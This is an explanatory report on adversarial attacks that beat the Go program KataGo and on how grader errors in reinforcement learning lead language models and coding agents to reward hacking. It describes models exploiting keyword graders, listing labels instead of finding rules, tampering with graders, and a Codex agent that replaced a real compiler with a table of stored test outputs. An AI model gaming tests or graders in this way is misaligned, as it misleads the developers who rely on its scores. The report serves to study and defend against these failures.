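Giving the adversary more than 600 search visits did not help and may have hurt, which suggests that its success doesn't depend on looking far ahead. But its strategy isn't trivial. Wang and colleagues tested several simple hand-written strategies against the patched KataGo, and none worked well.

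### Other programs and human attackers

An attack on one network might only exploit a quirk of that network's weights. To check this, Wang and colleagues ran the cyclic adversary, without retraining, against two other superhuman programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. It won 6.1% and 3.5% of the games, respectively. These rates are low, but the adversary was planning around KataGo's replies while its opponents replied differently. A player who loses to amateurs should win almost no games against such programs.

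Human players transferred the attack far better. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the strategy without a computer's help. Pelrine then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot run by another user on KGS. Pelrine even won after giving the bot a handicap of nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically any opponent. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. Other people have since used cyclic attacks against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and the closed-source FineArt.

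These wins matter more than the adversary's own win rates because they show that the weakness is a general misjudgement that a person can understand. They also show that an attacker can learn it from a program anyone can download, then use it against one whose network they have never seen. Timbers and colleagues had separately used a similar training method against a private replica of AlphaZero, winning 90% of games when the replica played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits. KataGo is therefore unlikely to be unusual among programs trained by self-play.

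### Three attempts at a defence

The obvious fix was to train KataGo on the positions it misjudged. From December 2022, 0.08% of its self-play training games started from positions where a cyclic attack was already under way. The original adversary's win rate dropped steadily, and by May 2023 it lost all 50 games against a new KataGo network using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then retrained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47% of 400 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

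In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence after it had run much longer, along with two of their own. One of their standards was that a program should not lose a game that an ordinary skilled human, taking over at the right moment without hindsight, could reliably have saved. None of the defended programs met this standard, although even an amateur can answer these attacks correctly almost every time.

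**Training on hand-made positions.** By the end of 2023, KataGo had trained on cyclic positions for a year because online players kept finding new variants. These made up a few tenths of a percent of its starting positions. The original adversary no longer won any games. Tseng and colleagues retrained the adversary and brought its win rate back to 92%, using about 8% as much compute as the defence had used. The new strategy differed only slightly from the old one.

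They also found an attack without a ring. They started from an early version of the adversary that had not yet learned the cyclic strategy, so that training would be more likely to find something new. The resulting gift attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. It relies on superko, a rule that forbids any move that recreates an earlier board position. KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones, which would not help KataGo even without superko. KataGo then needs to capture one back, but superko forbids the recapture, so one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. The mistake is strange because KataGo trained with superko and its network receives an input that marks the moves the rule forbids.

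KataGo's developer added positions from these new attacks to the training data in February 2024. Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic adversary against the May 2024 network. This adversary used a larger, elongated ring and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

The second defence trained the victim and the adversary in turn for nine rounds. In each round, the victim trained until it could handle the latest adversary, and the adversary then trained against the improved victim. The victim played 18% of its training games against a frozen adversary and the rest against itself to preserve its general strength.

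The victims learned to beat the attacks they had seen. With at least 16 visits, each could usually beat the adversary it had just trained against and all the earlier ones. But the adversary from the ninth round still won 59% of games against the final victim at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. All nine adversaries used rings, differing mainly in the size and position of the ring and the stones inside it. To a human, these differences are minor and don't make the attack any harder to stop.

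Tseng and colleagues then trained a separate adversary from outside the arms race. It also learned a cyclic attack, with an elongated ring and many stones left in atari, meaning the opponent could capture them on the next move. This atari attack won 81% of games at 512 visits, and training it took less than 5% of the compute used to train the victim. The defence had also made the victim somewhat weaker in ordinary play, and the original KataGo network beat it in 66% of games at 4,096 visits each.

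Like most strong Go programs of the time, KataGo used a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods of points. Tseng and colleagues replaced it with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, and trained the new program from scratch by self-play. They estimate that it reached the level of top humans at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals.

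The transformer was also vulnerable. The original cyclic adversary won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits without retraining, and 78% at 65,536 visits after retraining. The transformer misjudged rings even on an 11 × 11 board, where distances are much shorter.

### What more search can fix

The table shows how often attacks succeeded at different amounts of search by the victim, as measured by Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues. The last column compares the total training compute of attacker and victim. (For the original attack it gives 10% instead of 14%, because Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of KataGo's training.)

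| Victim | Attack | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Attacker's compute as a share of the victim's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | Original cyclic | – | 97% | – | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | – | 47% | – | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained cyclic | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
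| Victim after nine rounds | Ninth-round cyclic | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Victim after nine rounds | Atari | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | – | – | 78% | 467% |

Giving the victim more search helps it against every attack measured at more than one search level, but by very different amounts. The atari attack almost stops working when the victim's search grows eightfold, but the attack on the May 2024 network still wins more than half its games after a sixteenfold increase.

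Search can't fully make up for the network's errors, because the network guides it. If the network rates the ring as safe, the search tends to spend few visits on the sequence that captures it, and the network's values for the positions reached there may be badly wrong. Extra visits correct the error only if they reach the capture itself, and by the time the capture is close enough to reach, it may be too late to save the ring.

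When the victim searches more, training an attacker also takes more compute, because the training games are slower. For the atari attack, training to beat a victim with four times as many visits took slightly more than four times the compute. This protection is useful, but the defender has to run the extra search on every move of every game, including the vast majority that involve no attack.

### Where the weakness comes from

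Convolutional networks were the first suspected cause. KataGo's developer suggested that they learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, working from point to point, and that this method fails on large rings. This is plausible, and all the programs first found to be vulnerable probably used such networks, but the transformer's losses are strong evidence that it isn't the full explanation. Those losses don't rule out a contribution from the architecture, because the transformer had far less training than KataGo, and Tseng and colleagues accept that a much deeper one might do better. They also cite a study in which a hybrid of the two designs judged a set of cyclic positions better than a convolutional network did but still got some of them wrong.

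That leaves the training method as the main cause Tseng and colleagues suspect. In self-play, the opponent shares the learner's mistakes. If a program wrongly evaluates rings as safe, its copy will not try to capture one, so no game result will correct the error. A human or a varied population of opponents might have tried it sooner. This explanation fits what the programs have in common, but they reach it mostly by ruling out alternatives. A direct test would be to train a Go program of similar strength by another method, such as a league with exploiters, and then attack it in the same way.

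Narrow experience also can't fully explain these failures. After December 2022, KataGo trained on many thousands of cyclic positions, and the victim in the arms race played whole games against cyclic adversaries. Both learned to handle the versions of the attack they met but failed against close variants. A person who understands why one ring is in danger can recognise the same danger in a ring of any size. The networks seem to have learned a separate response to each example, so part of the problem is how they generalise.

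Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activity on a position containing a ring with its activity on the same position with one stone changed to break the ring. The difference appeared suddenly at one layer, in a few of its channels. Training on cyclic positions shifted the same channels in much the same way as breaking the ring did. These results show where the network's treatment of rings changes, but not yet why it generalises so poorly.

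Limited search is the weakest of the proposed explanations. A program that could search the whole game would never lose a ring by mistake, but it would never make any other blunder either. A human amateur avoids this one after reading a handful of moves, while KataGo missed it at ten million visits, so the problem is how the network guides the search.

### Are the attacks getting harder?

The defences helped somewhat. The original adversary won 97% of games at 4,096 visits, and no later attack on KataGo's official networks has matched that in the published tests. In the nine-round arms race, finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as training KataGo to defend against them. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that much more of this training could eventually make KataGo impractical to exploit because of the compute required.

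The compute figures are less encouraging for the defender. The adversary that beat the May 2024 network took 3,671 GPU-days to train in total, compared with 2,223 for the original adversary. But KataGo's own training had nearly doubled in the meantime, to about 41,500 GPU-days, so the adversary's compute fell slightly as a share of KataGo's, from 10% to 9%. An attacker who keeps the old adversary also doesn't have to start again each time the defender releases a new network. Most of the 3,671 GPU-days went into earlier versions, and by subtraction the last stage of retraining took only about 290, less than 1% of the compute used to train KataGo.

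The attacks have become less reliable, but there is little sign that the compute they need is becoming prohibitive. Tseng and colleagues suggest finding varied attacks with less compute, so that the victim can train on many more of them, or developing training methods that generalise from fewer examples. The second would address the cause more directly, since the defended programs had already trained on many rings. They also suggest letting the victim keep learning after release, so that attackers would no longer have a fixed target.

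### KataGo's new networks

According to its training site, KataGo has since adopted transformer networks, which its developers call stronger and more efficient than all their earlier models. A release on 29 July 2026 added official support for them, and the first ones joined the main training run on 25 August. Self-play was due to switch to them shortly afterwards, and training with them was under way by 15 September. The developers suspect that the new networks are still weaker than they should be because of problems in training.

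The site's list of updates has no entry on the cyclic attack. Its strength ratings don't show whether the new networks are vulnerable to it, because they come from games between KataGo networks. The developers use a variety of networks to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects, but none of them is trying to capture rings. The earlier transformer's losses are a good reason not to assume that the new architecture has fixed the problem. But the new networks are much stronger and may have learned from years of cyclic positions, so we can't judge how vulnerable they are from those losses.

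### A human win of the ordinary kind

In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, beat KataGo 2–1 in a match in Seoul. Pelrine and others had beaten KataGo years earlier with the cyclic attack, so PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* is wrong to describe Shin as the first human to defeat it. The Korean newspaper report by 천 (2026), *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, is more careful, calling Shin the first professional to win an official game against KataGo, though with a two-stone handicap.

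The conditions heavily favoured Shin. Shin had five hours per game and then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not compute during Shin's turns, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a report in Guangzhou's Yangcheng Evening News (羊城晚报). The same report values the two extra stones at about 17 points. *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), in the Hong Kong Economic Journal (信報財經新聞), puts Shin's lead at the start of the deciding game at 18.5 points, with a 99% chance of winning.

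Shin lost the first game badly, then set out to protect the two-stone lead. In the second game, Shin chose an opening that settled a large part of the board early, which left KataGo less room to catch up, and won by 4.5 points. The deciding game was a contest over territory with little fighting, and Shin won it by 11.5 points. If two stones are worth 17 to 18.5 points, KataGo outplayed Shin by about 12 to 14 points in the second game and 6 to 7 in the third, but not by enough to overcome the handicap.

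The match is therefore evidence of how much stronger KataGo is than the best human in ordinary play when KataGo has little time to think. Based on these three games, the gap is roughly two stones. The match provides little evidence of how KataGo would do against an opponent looking for a specific weakness. Shin needed a two-stone head start to win by a few points, but Pelrine used the cyclic attack to beat a KataGo bot that had a nine-stone head start.

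## What a grader's mistakes do to training

KataGo's training scored every game correctly, so its blind spots came from positions missing from its training games. Outside games, the score can be wrong. Most research on such errors concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a language model on tasks whose answers a program can check. Experiments published in 2026 report effects ranging from almost no harm to complete collapse, and simple arithmetic explains much of that range.

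### How many accepted answers are wrong

A grader's false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts, and its false negative rate (FNR) is the share of correct outputs that it rejects. If a share s of a policy's outputs is correct, the grader accepts a share

p = s(1 − FNR) + (1 − s)FPR

The first term counts the correct outputs that get through, and the second counts the wrong ones.

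Suppose a grader with a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of zero checks 1,000 outputs. If 10% of them are correct, it accepts all 100 of those and 45 of the 900 wrong ones, so 31% of what it accepts is wrong. If only 1% are correct, it accepts 10 correct outputs and about 50 wrong ones, so 83% of what it accepts is wrong. The grader's error rates are the same in both cases, but the harder task produces fewer correct outputs, so wrong ones make up a larger share of what it accepts.

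Developers often train a model further on its own accepted outputs, and wrong outputs among them measurably reduce the improvement. In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had a small language model write programs for competitive programming problems. They then fine-tuned it on 1,300 of these programs and controlled the batch's precision, meaning the share that really passed every test. At 100% precision, the model solved 7.4 percentage points more of the problems it had not trained on. The gain was 5.4 points at 75% precision, 3.6 at 50% and 1.9 at 25%, so it was nearly proportional to precision. At that rate, training on outputs accepted by the 5% grader above would give about 69% of the full gain when a tenth of the outputs are correct. When one in a hundred is correct, it would give about 17%, if the pattern holds at such low precision.

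### How a trick spreads

The formula describes one moment. Training then changes the outputs, and it favours whatever the grader accepted.

Suppose a policy has two ways of answering. An honest method gets the right answer and passes 60% of the time. A trick always gives a wrong answer that the grader accepts. In a simple model of learning, the multiplicative update, each step multiplies a method's weight by exp(η × its average reward), where η is the step size. With η = 1, the ratio of the trick's weight to the honest method's grows by a factor of exp(1 − 0.6), or about 1.49, per step. If the trick starts with a thousandth of the honest method's weight, it overtakes the honest method at step 18, since ln(1,000)/0.4 ≈ 17.3.

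| Step | Outputs that use the trick | Score from the grader | Outputs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 60% | 60% |
| 10 | 5% | 62% | 57% |
| 18 | 57% | 83% | 26% |
| 25 | 96% | 98% | 3% |

Little changes in the first ten steps. The score then climbs steeply, and a developer watching only the score would think training had started to work.

How quickly the trick overtakes the honest method depends on how often the honest method passes. It would take 139 steps if the honest method passed 95% of the time, but only eight if it passed 10% of the time. The model also assumes that the policy already uses the trick occasionally. A run of 500 steps with 256 answers per step samples 128,000 answers. A trick that starts at one in a thousand answers will appear within the first few steps, but one that starts at one in ten million will probably never appear, so training would have no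 chance to reward it.

### Random errors and learnable errors

The trick works because the grader makes the same mistake every time. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the output is correct, and systematic if it depends on something else about the output, such as its format or a keyword.

To see what random errors do, rearrange the acceptance formula:

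p = FPR + (1 − FPR − FNR)s

Youden's J is 1 minus the sum of the grader's false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR). Suppose one method is correct 60% of the time and another 50%, and the grader has an FPR of 20% and an FNR of 10%, so J is 0.7. The grader accepts 62% of the first method's answers and 55% of the second's. The better method still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from 10 points to 7, and detecting it takes roughly twice as many samples. Random errors therefore slow learning without changing its direction, as long as J is positive. If J is zero, both methods get the same score, and if J is negative, the worse method scores higher.

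When the grader's errors are systematic, its FPR depends on which wrong answers the policy gives, so it can change as the policy trains. In the example with the trick, the grader accepts about 0.25% of wrong answers at step 0 and about 98% at step 25.

A theorem about reward functions gives much the same dividing line. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a score hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the expected score while lowering the expected value of the true goal. If a learner can freely adjust its probabilities by small amounts, a score is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the goal does, apart from trivial cases in which the score or the goal rates every policy the same.

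A policy's expected score is the average of its outputs' scores, weighted by the policy's probabilities, and the expected value of the goal is an average with the same weights. Unless the two averages always rise and fall together, some small shift of probability raises one and lowers the other. With a pass/fail grader, a single wrong verdict makes such a shift possible. Suppose a policy's answers are 50% correct, 10% wrong but accepted, and 40% rejected. A shift to 45%, 20% and 35% raises the score from 60% to 65%, even though fewer answers are correct. Purely random errors leave the score unhackable as long as J is positive, because the expected score still rises whenever correctness does.

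The theorem assumes a fixed environment and fixed rewards that depend only on the current state and action. It also assumes that the learner can freely adjust its action probabilities. If the learner must choose from a finite list of policies, a score can differ from the goal and still be unhackable. The theorem shows that some change of policy would raise the score while doing worse on the goal, but not whether training will find that change. A grader that errs on one output in a billion therefore counts as hackable, just like one that accepts anything containing a keyword.

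Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when training does make such a switch. They assume that the grader accepts every correct answer and that training always moves in the direction that raises the score fastest. Let q be the share of accepted answers that are wrong, so that correctness is p(1 − q). Its rate of change is

(1 − q) × (growth of p) − p × (growth of q)

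Correctness falls once the growing share of wrong answers costs more than the extra acceptances bring in.

The simplest case has one correct answer, one wrong answer that the grader accepts, and one that it rejects. Both accepted answers earn the same reward, but this kind of training raises each one's probability in proportion to its current value, so the more common one's lead grows. In a slightly larger simulation, correctness rose throughout when 10% of the accepted answers were wrong at the start. It rose and then fell when 30% were wrong, and fell from the beginning when 50% were wrong.

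### How much random error training tolerates

Most of the experiments use a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close variant. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely. If every answer in the group gets the same reward, the problem contributes nothing.

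In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B, an open-weight language model, on 374 basic Python problems with three tests each. Each time a problem came up in their main experiment, they reversed all the test results for its group of answers with probability p. Reversing a group flips the sign of every answer's advantage, so on average each advantage is (1 − 2p) times its true value and keeps the right sign as long as p is below one half.

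The results fit this. Without errors, training raised the model's average score on 90 other problems from 0.49 to 0.89. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the final score was within 0.01 of that, and at 30% it was about 0.02 lower. At 40%, the loss was substantial. The margins of error are wider than the smaller losses (at 20%, the true effect could be anything from a loss of 0.029 to a gain of 0.018), but even a loss of 0.029 is modest compared with the total gain of 0.40.

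Errors that affected single answers did more harm. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the grades of 10% of answers individually, the model finished at 0.86, compared with 0.88 for the clean run at the same step. The difference is tentative because they had only one or two runs for most settings, but it might be real, given how the advantage is calculated. If all eight answers in a group are correct, the model normally learns nothing from that group. But if the grader wrongly rejects one of them, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38 each, so training pushes the model strongly away from a correct answer.

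The title of their paper overstates what the experiments show. Plesner and colleagues acknowledge that redrawn errors do not represent a grader's persistent blind spots. When they replaced the tests with a language model that predicted whether the code would pass, the result depended heavily on which model they used, though they ran each one only once. The policy peaked at 0.87 with a judge of 30 billion parameters. With a judge of 4 billion, it peaked at 0.70 and then declined, while the judge's scores kept rising.

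Tolerance also varies between models. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty graders in RLVR. In one of them, a Qwen model reached 72% on a mathematics benchmark when the grader reversed its verdicts on 40% of the questions, compared with 76% without errors, but a Llama model collapsed when 30% were reversed. In another, random rewards improved a Qwen model's score on the same benchmark by 21 points, nearly as much as the 29 points from correct rewards. Other model families gained little or got worse. The theory predicts no learning from random rewards, and researchers still disagree about why the Qwen model improved. One possible explanation is that it had seen the test questions before, since it could complete more than half of them when given the first 60% of each. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, so good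 results with faulty graders may be due more to Qwen than to the graders.

### Errors that a policy learns to trigger

Egashira and colleagues put known faults into an exact grader. The task was adding and subtracting strings of long decimals, so they always knew the true answer. They trained two models for 500 steps with each fault and measured real accuracy on new problems.

| Grader | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
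|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 21% | 16% |
| Exact | 86% | 94% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82% | 87% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84% | 80% |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85% | 93% |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the right one | 69% | 54% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64% | 54% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2% |

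Training with a grader that accepted half of all wrong answers at random lowered the score by a few points, while training with one that accepted any answer containing the word "python" made the policy collapse. Few answers contained "python" before training, so a developer who compared the graders' false positive rates at that point would have preferred the second one.

The two keywords are equally easy to produce, but they led to different behavior. Models that learned to open with "Certainly" then did the sum, mostly correctly, while models that learned to write "python" produced code they could not run and made up a result. To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues averaged the true advantages, as an exact grader would assign them, of the answers that contain a given phrase. They call this average the phrase's conditional advantage. It is positive if answers with the phrase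 tend to be better than the rest.

They then trained about 60 more models, each with a grader that accepted a different three-word phrase. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, and those with a positive one led to a plateau, where accuracy stopped improving too early. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage had almost no effect. "Reason step by" and "let me verify" both had slightly negative conditional advantages, but the first appeared in 13% of answers before training and the second in 6%. The model rewarded for "reason step by" ended up repeating its instructions over and over, and its accuracy was 2%. The model rewarded for "let me verify" dropped the phrase and reached 89% accuracy.

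A grader that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer did more damage than one that accepted them on both sides, even though the one-sided grader started with a lower false positive rate. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided reward taught the model to aim too high or too low.

These faults were all artificial, but *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied a weakness that a designer could easily overlook. The task was to find the general rule behind a set of labelled examples. The grader checked only whether the answer gave every example the right label, so a model could pass by listing the labels without finding a rule. According to Gupta and Joshi's review, one model trained with RLVR used this shortcut on up to 74% of the hard tasks. In a training run, the grader's score and the true score began to diverge at about step 250. The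 gap stayed near zero when the grader also required the answer to hold for renamed versions of the same problem, where a list of labels fails.

### A leaky test suite that did little damage

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested whether any persistent hole in a grader ruins training, as these results might suggest. The study used a set of Python problems that developers actually train on, and its main predictions and analyses were registered in advance. One group of models trained with the original tests, about three per problem, and the other with about 105 different tests per problem. Everything else was the same. Each group had five runs of 400 steps on 250 problems, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

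The original tests rewarded programs that were wrong. On the problems where Zhang had already found gaps in the tests, 46% of the rewarded programs failed the larger suite, compared with 2% on the other problems. Models trained on the original tests also earned 8.4 points more reward than the other group. But on 292 problems that neither group had seen, they scored only 0.2 points lower, and a loss of more than 0.75 points was unlikely.

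A loss within that bound could still matter. Training improved both groups by only two or three points on the new Python problems and less on a second benchmark, so a loss of 0.75 points would be about a third of the improvement. The larger suite also made mistakes. Zhang checked all 2,821 programs that the original tests had rewarded and the larger suite had rejected, and found that only 48% were wrong. Most of the others were rejected because of problems with the larger suite's inputs or time limits.

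Still, the wrong programs made up about the same share of rewarded programs at the end of training as at the start. They also turned up in samples from the untrained model, and for the problem with the most wrong programs, all 55 were different. In another experiment, with two other small models, the share did not grow over 800 steps either, although for one model the experiment could easily have missed a rise of four points.

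The most likely explanation is that each gap in the tests affected only one problem. A wrong program that passes three weak tests for one task is useless for the next, whereas the word "python" earned a reward on every sum. Training in Zhang's experiment kept rewarding wrong programs, but the model had no general habit to learn from them.

### Is it worse to accept wrong answers or to reject right ones?

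Developers can often trade one kind of error for the other by making a grader stricter. Zhou and colleagues found that strictness does very little harm when the grader only selects training data. With the size of the training set fixed, hiding three quarters of the correct programs for each problem changed the result by 0.03 points, while replacing a quarter of the correct programs with wrong ones lowered it by 1.6 points. A strict grader needs more candidates to fill a training set of the same size. Quadrupling the candidates per problem raised the result by 1.6 points when programs had to pass every test, but had no measurable effect when they had to pass only half.

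In reinforcement learning the grader's verdict is the reward, so a wrong rejection punishes a correct answer. Zhou and colleagues repeated their comparison with GRPO, and this time wrong rejections disturbed training more than wrong acceptances did. With an exact grader, 49% of groups had identical rewards and gave no training signal. When the grader rejected a quarter of correct answers, only 14% of groups had identical rewards, but much of the added signal pushed the model away from correct answers. On new problems, models trained with wrong rejections scored 1.9 points lower than those trained with wrong acceptances, but the uncertainty runs from 5.1 points lower to 1.0 higher.

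Other evidence is mixed on whether randomly accepting wrong answers does more harm than randomly rejecting right ones. In the arithmetic experiment, accepting half the wrong answers hurt Qwen more than rejecting half the right ones, but it hurt OLMo less. A study in Gupta and Joshi's review compared the two kinds of error on coding problems at the same value of J and found wrong acceptances slightly more harmful.

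When a grader systematically rejects correct answers, the policy can avoid the rejection by changing whatever triggers it, and this usually leaves the answer correct. Qwen, for example, learned to do its math in Chinese when its grader rejected everything in English. But if the grader systematically accepts wrong answers, the policy has no incentive to change them. So a grader that is too strict about form is usually safer than one with a loophole. The exception is a grader that rejects every answer to some kind of problem, because the model then learns nothing from those problems.

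### Why the results differ

The type of error explains the largest differences between these results. Plesner and colleagues redrew their errors each time, so the model had no pattern to learn. In Zhang's test suite, each error was permanent but affected only one problem. Egashira and colleagues and Helff and colleagues studied errors that a model could trigger on every problem with a single habit, and those did the most harm. Ranking the graders by overall error rate would not have matched their ranking by harm.

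Whether the policy can find the exploit matters almost as much. Egashira and colleagues also trained a model that had already learned to follow instructions. It never wrote "python", so the fault that had destroyed the other models had no effect on it. The fault was also harmless when it fired only half the time, because writing "python" no longer gave an advantage. Applying one model's results to another is risky, since a more capable model may find a shortcut that a weaker one never tried.

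The effect of task difficulty has been tested less directly. None of the controlled experiments described here varied difficulty while keeping the grader's fault the same. The arithmetic implies that difficulty should matter for two reasons. On hard tasks, a larger share of the answers the grader accepts are wrong, and a trick competes with fewer honest solutions for reward. Two findings fit this: the shortcut was common on hard logic tasks, and in a coding experiment in Gupta and Joshi's review, models were most likely to tamper with their grader when honest rewards were scarce.

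A short training run can miss a problem that a longer one would reveal. The grader that accepted near misses was accepting nearly every answer by about step 50, but the labelling shortcut did not show until step 250. Zhang's longest runs lasted 800 steps, which may still be short compared with commercial training, and Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer runs.

### What audits can add

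Moya and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee detecting wrongly accepted answers from the training data alone. Two worlds could have the same grader, model and random choices, yet every accepted answer is correct in one and some are wrong in the other. Because training uses only the grader's verdicts, both worlds produce the same record, and any alarm based on that record goes off in both or in neither. A monitor can do better if it has knowledge of the task that the verdicts do not contain.

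They use "audit" to mean a reliable check on whether an accepted answer is correct. They tested audits on a task where a small language model had to turn six digits into twelve according to a rule. The grader checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. Training lasted 20 rounds, with 320 answers in all. In the runs with audits, training also made the model less likely to give the kinds of answer that audits had shown to be wrong, with an adjustment meant to avoid changing the acceptance rate.

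| | Accepted | Correct | Audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 31% | – |
| After training, no audits | 99% | 2% | 0 |
| After training, a quarter of accepted answers audited | 99.5% | 95% | 72 |
| After training, all accepted answers audited | 99% | 97% | 293 |

With a quarter of the audits, the model kept nearly all the benefit. A version without the adjustment improved more slowly at first but did just as well by the end.

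Seventy-two audits were enough because the wrong answers were all of one kind and made up more than half of the accepted answers from the start. Rare errors take far more audits to find. If a share h of accepted answers is wrong, the chance that n random audits include at least one wrong answer is 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of including one, a developer needs 29 audits when 10% of accepted answers are wrong, 299 when 1% are, and 2,995 when 0.1% are.

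A trick becomes easier to find as it spreads. In the earlier example with the honest method and the trick, a 95% chance of catching the trick requires about 1,800 audits at step 0 but only 35 at step 10, when correctness has slipped from 60% to 57%. By step 18, correctness has fallen to 26%. Doing a few audits at regular intervals is therefore a better use of a limited budget than doing them all before training, at least against errors that spread.

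Checking the grader before training works well for errors that don't change during training, like those in Zhang's test suite. Zhang ran 16 programs from the untrained model on each problem and compared the verdicts of the two suites. The comparison closely predicted which problems would later reward wrong programs (a rank correlation of 0.80). Repairing the tests for the worst 18 of the 250 problems would have removed about half of the wrongly rewarded programs, by the larger suite's count.

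Egashira and colleagues tried replacing the faulty grader with the exact one at regular intervals. When they did this at every tenth step, training that would have plateaued was only delayed. To prevent the collapse caused by "python", they needed the exact grader at every second step. In most cases the model kept using the trigger but learned to give correct answers alongside it, so the faulty grader still accepted every answer and the model learned only from the exact one.

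## Coding: passing the tests without doing the task

A model that can only submit answers can cheat a grader only by exploiting the grader's mistakes. A coding agent, which is a language model that runs commands and edits files to complete a task, may also be able to rewrite the tests, change the recorded score or look up the answer. Developers train and rank these agents largely by whether their code passes tests, so these shortcuts affect both what agents learn and how good they appear to be.

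### What a test suite checks

A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list with an odd number of entries, and an agent submits this Python code:

```python
def median(numbers):
    return numbers[len(numbers) // 2]
```

A function that should return the median of a list instead returns the middle element without sorting the list first. It passes three tests, on [7], [1, 2, 3] and [2, 4, 9, 10, 30], because those lists are already in order. Given [9, 1, 5], it returns 1 instead of 5.

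Here the tests cover too little. An agent could also pass by editing the tests to accept whatever its function returns, or by copying a correct median function left in the project folder. The copied function would work, but passing would not show whether the agent could have written it.

Many measurements of these problems use SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from the code-hosting site GitHub. The agent receives a bug report and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. The harness, the software that runs and scores submissions, then applies the patch and runs the project's tests. SWE-bench Verified, Pro and Multilingual are variants with different tasks.

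### Tests that cover too little

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how far visible tests overstate the quality of agents' programs. Its 30 tasks range from a parser for the JSON data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000 lines). The agents could see and run one test suite, which tests each required feature separately. A held-out suite, which they never saw, tests the features in combination. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another group rows, while a held-out test does both in one query. The written specification also requires these combinations, and the reference programs pass both suites.

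Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the two pass rates the reward hacking gap:

Δ = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

Nearly all the agents came close to full marks on the visible tests, but their gaps were large. Anthropic's Claude Code had a gap of roughly 43 to 48 points, depending on how the surrounding software chose which drafts to develop. The gaps also grew with program size. The 90th percentile gap, which a tenth of runs exceed, rose by 27 or 28 points (the paper gives both figures) for every tenfold increase in lines of code, or about 50 points from the smallest task to the largest. The fit is loose, with an R² of 0.21, so size is a poor guide to the gap on any particular task.

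"Reward hacking gap" is a misleading name, because deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agents had built each feature separately and the features did not work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, partly because its code for grouping rows could not handle columns from a joined table. A programmer could make the same mistake without trying to game the tests. The gap is still a useful measure of how much a developer who relies on the visible tests will overestimate the program.

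One exploit came from a task to write a C compiler. OpenAI's Codex agent wrote a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Later in the same run, it produced a 2,900-line table of stored outputs for the visible test programs, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The search software ranked drafts by their score on the visible tests, so it selected the table over the compiler.

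Adding more visible tests did not reliably solve the problem. When Zhao and colleagues added tests that combined features, the gap on a database task fell from 35 points to 9. It rose by 25 points on the C compiler and hardly changed on several other tasks. Zhao and colleagues suggest that extra tests help an agent that could already build the right thing but had no reason to, and can widen the gap when the task is too hard for the agent.

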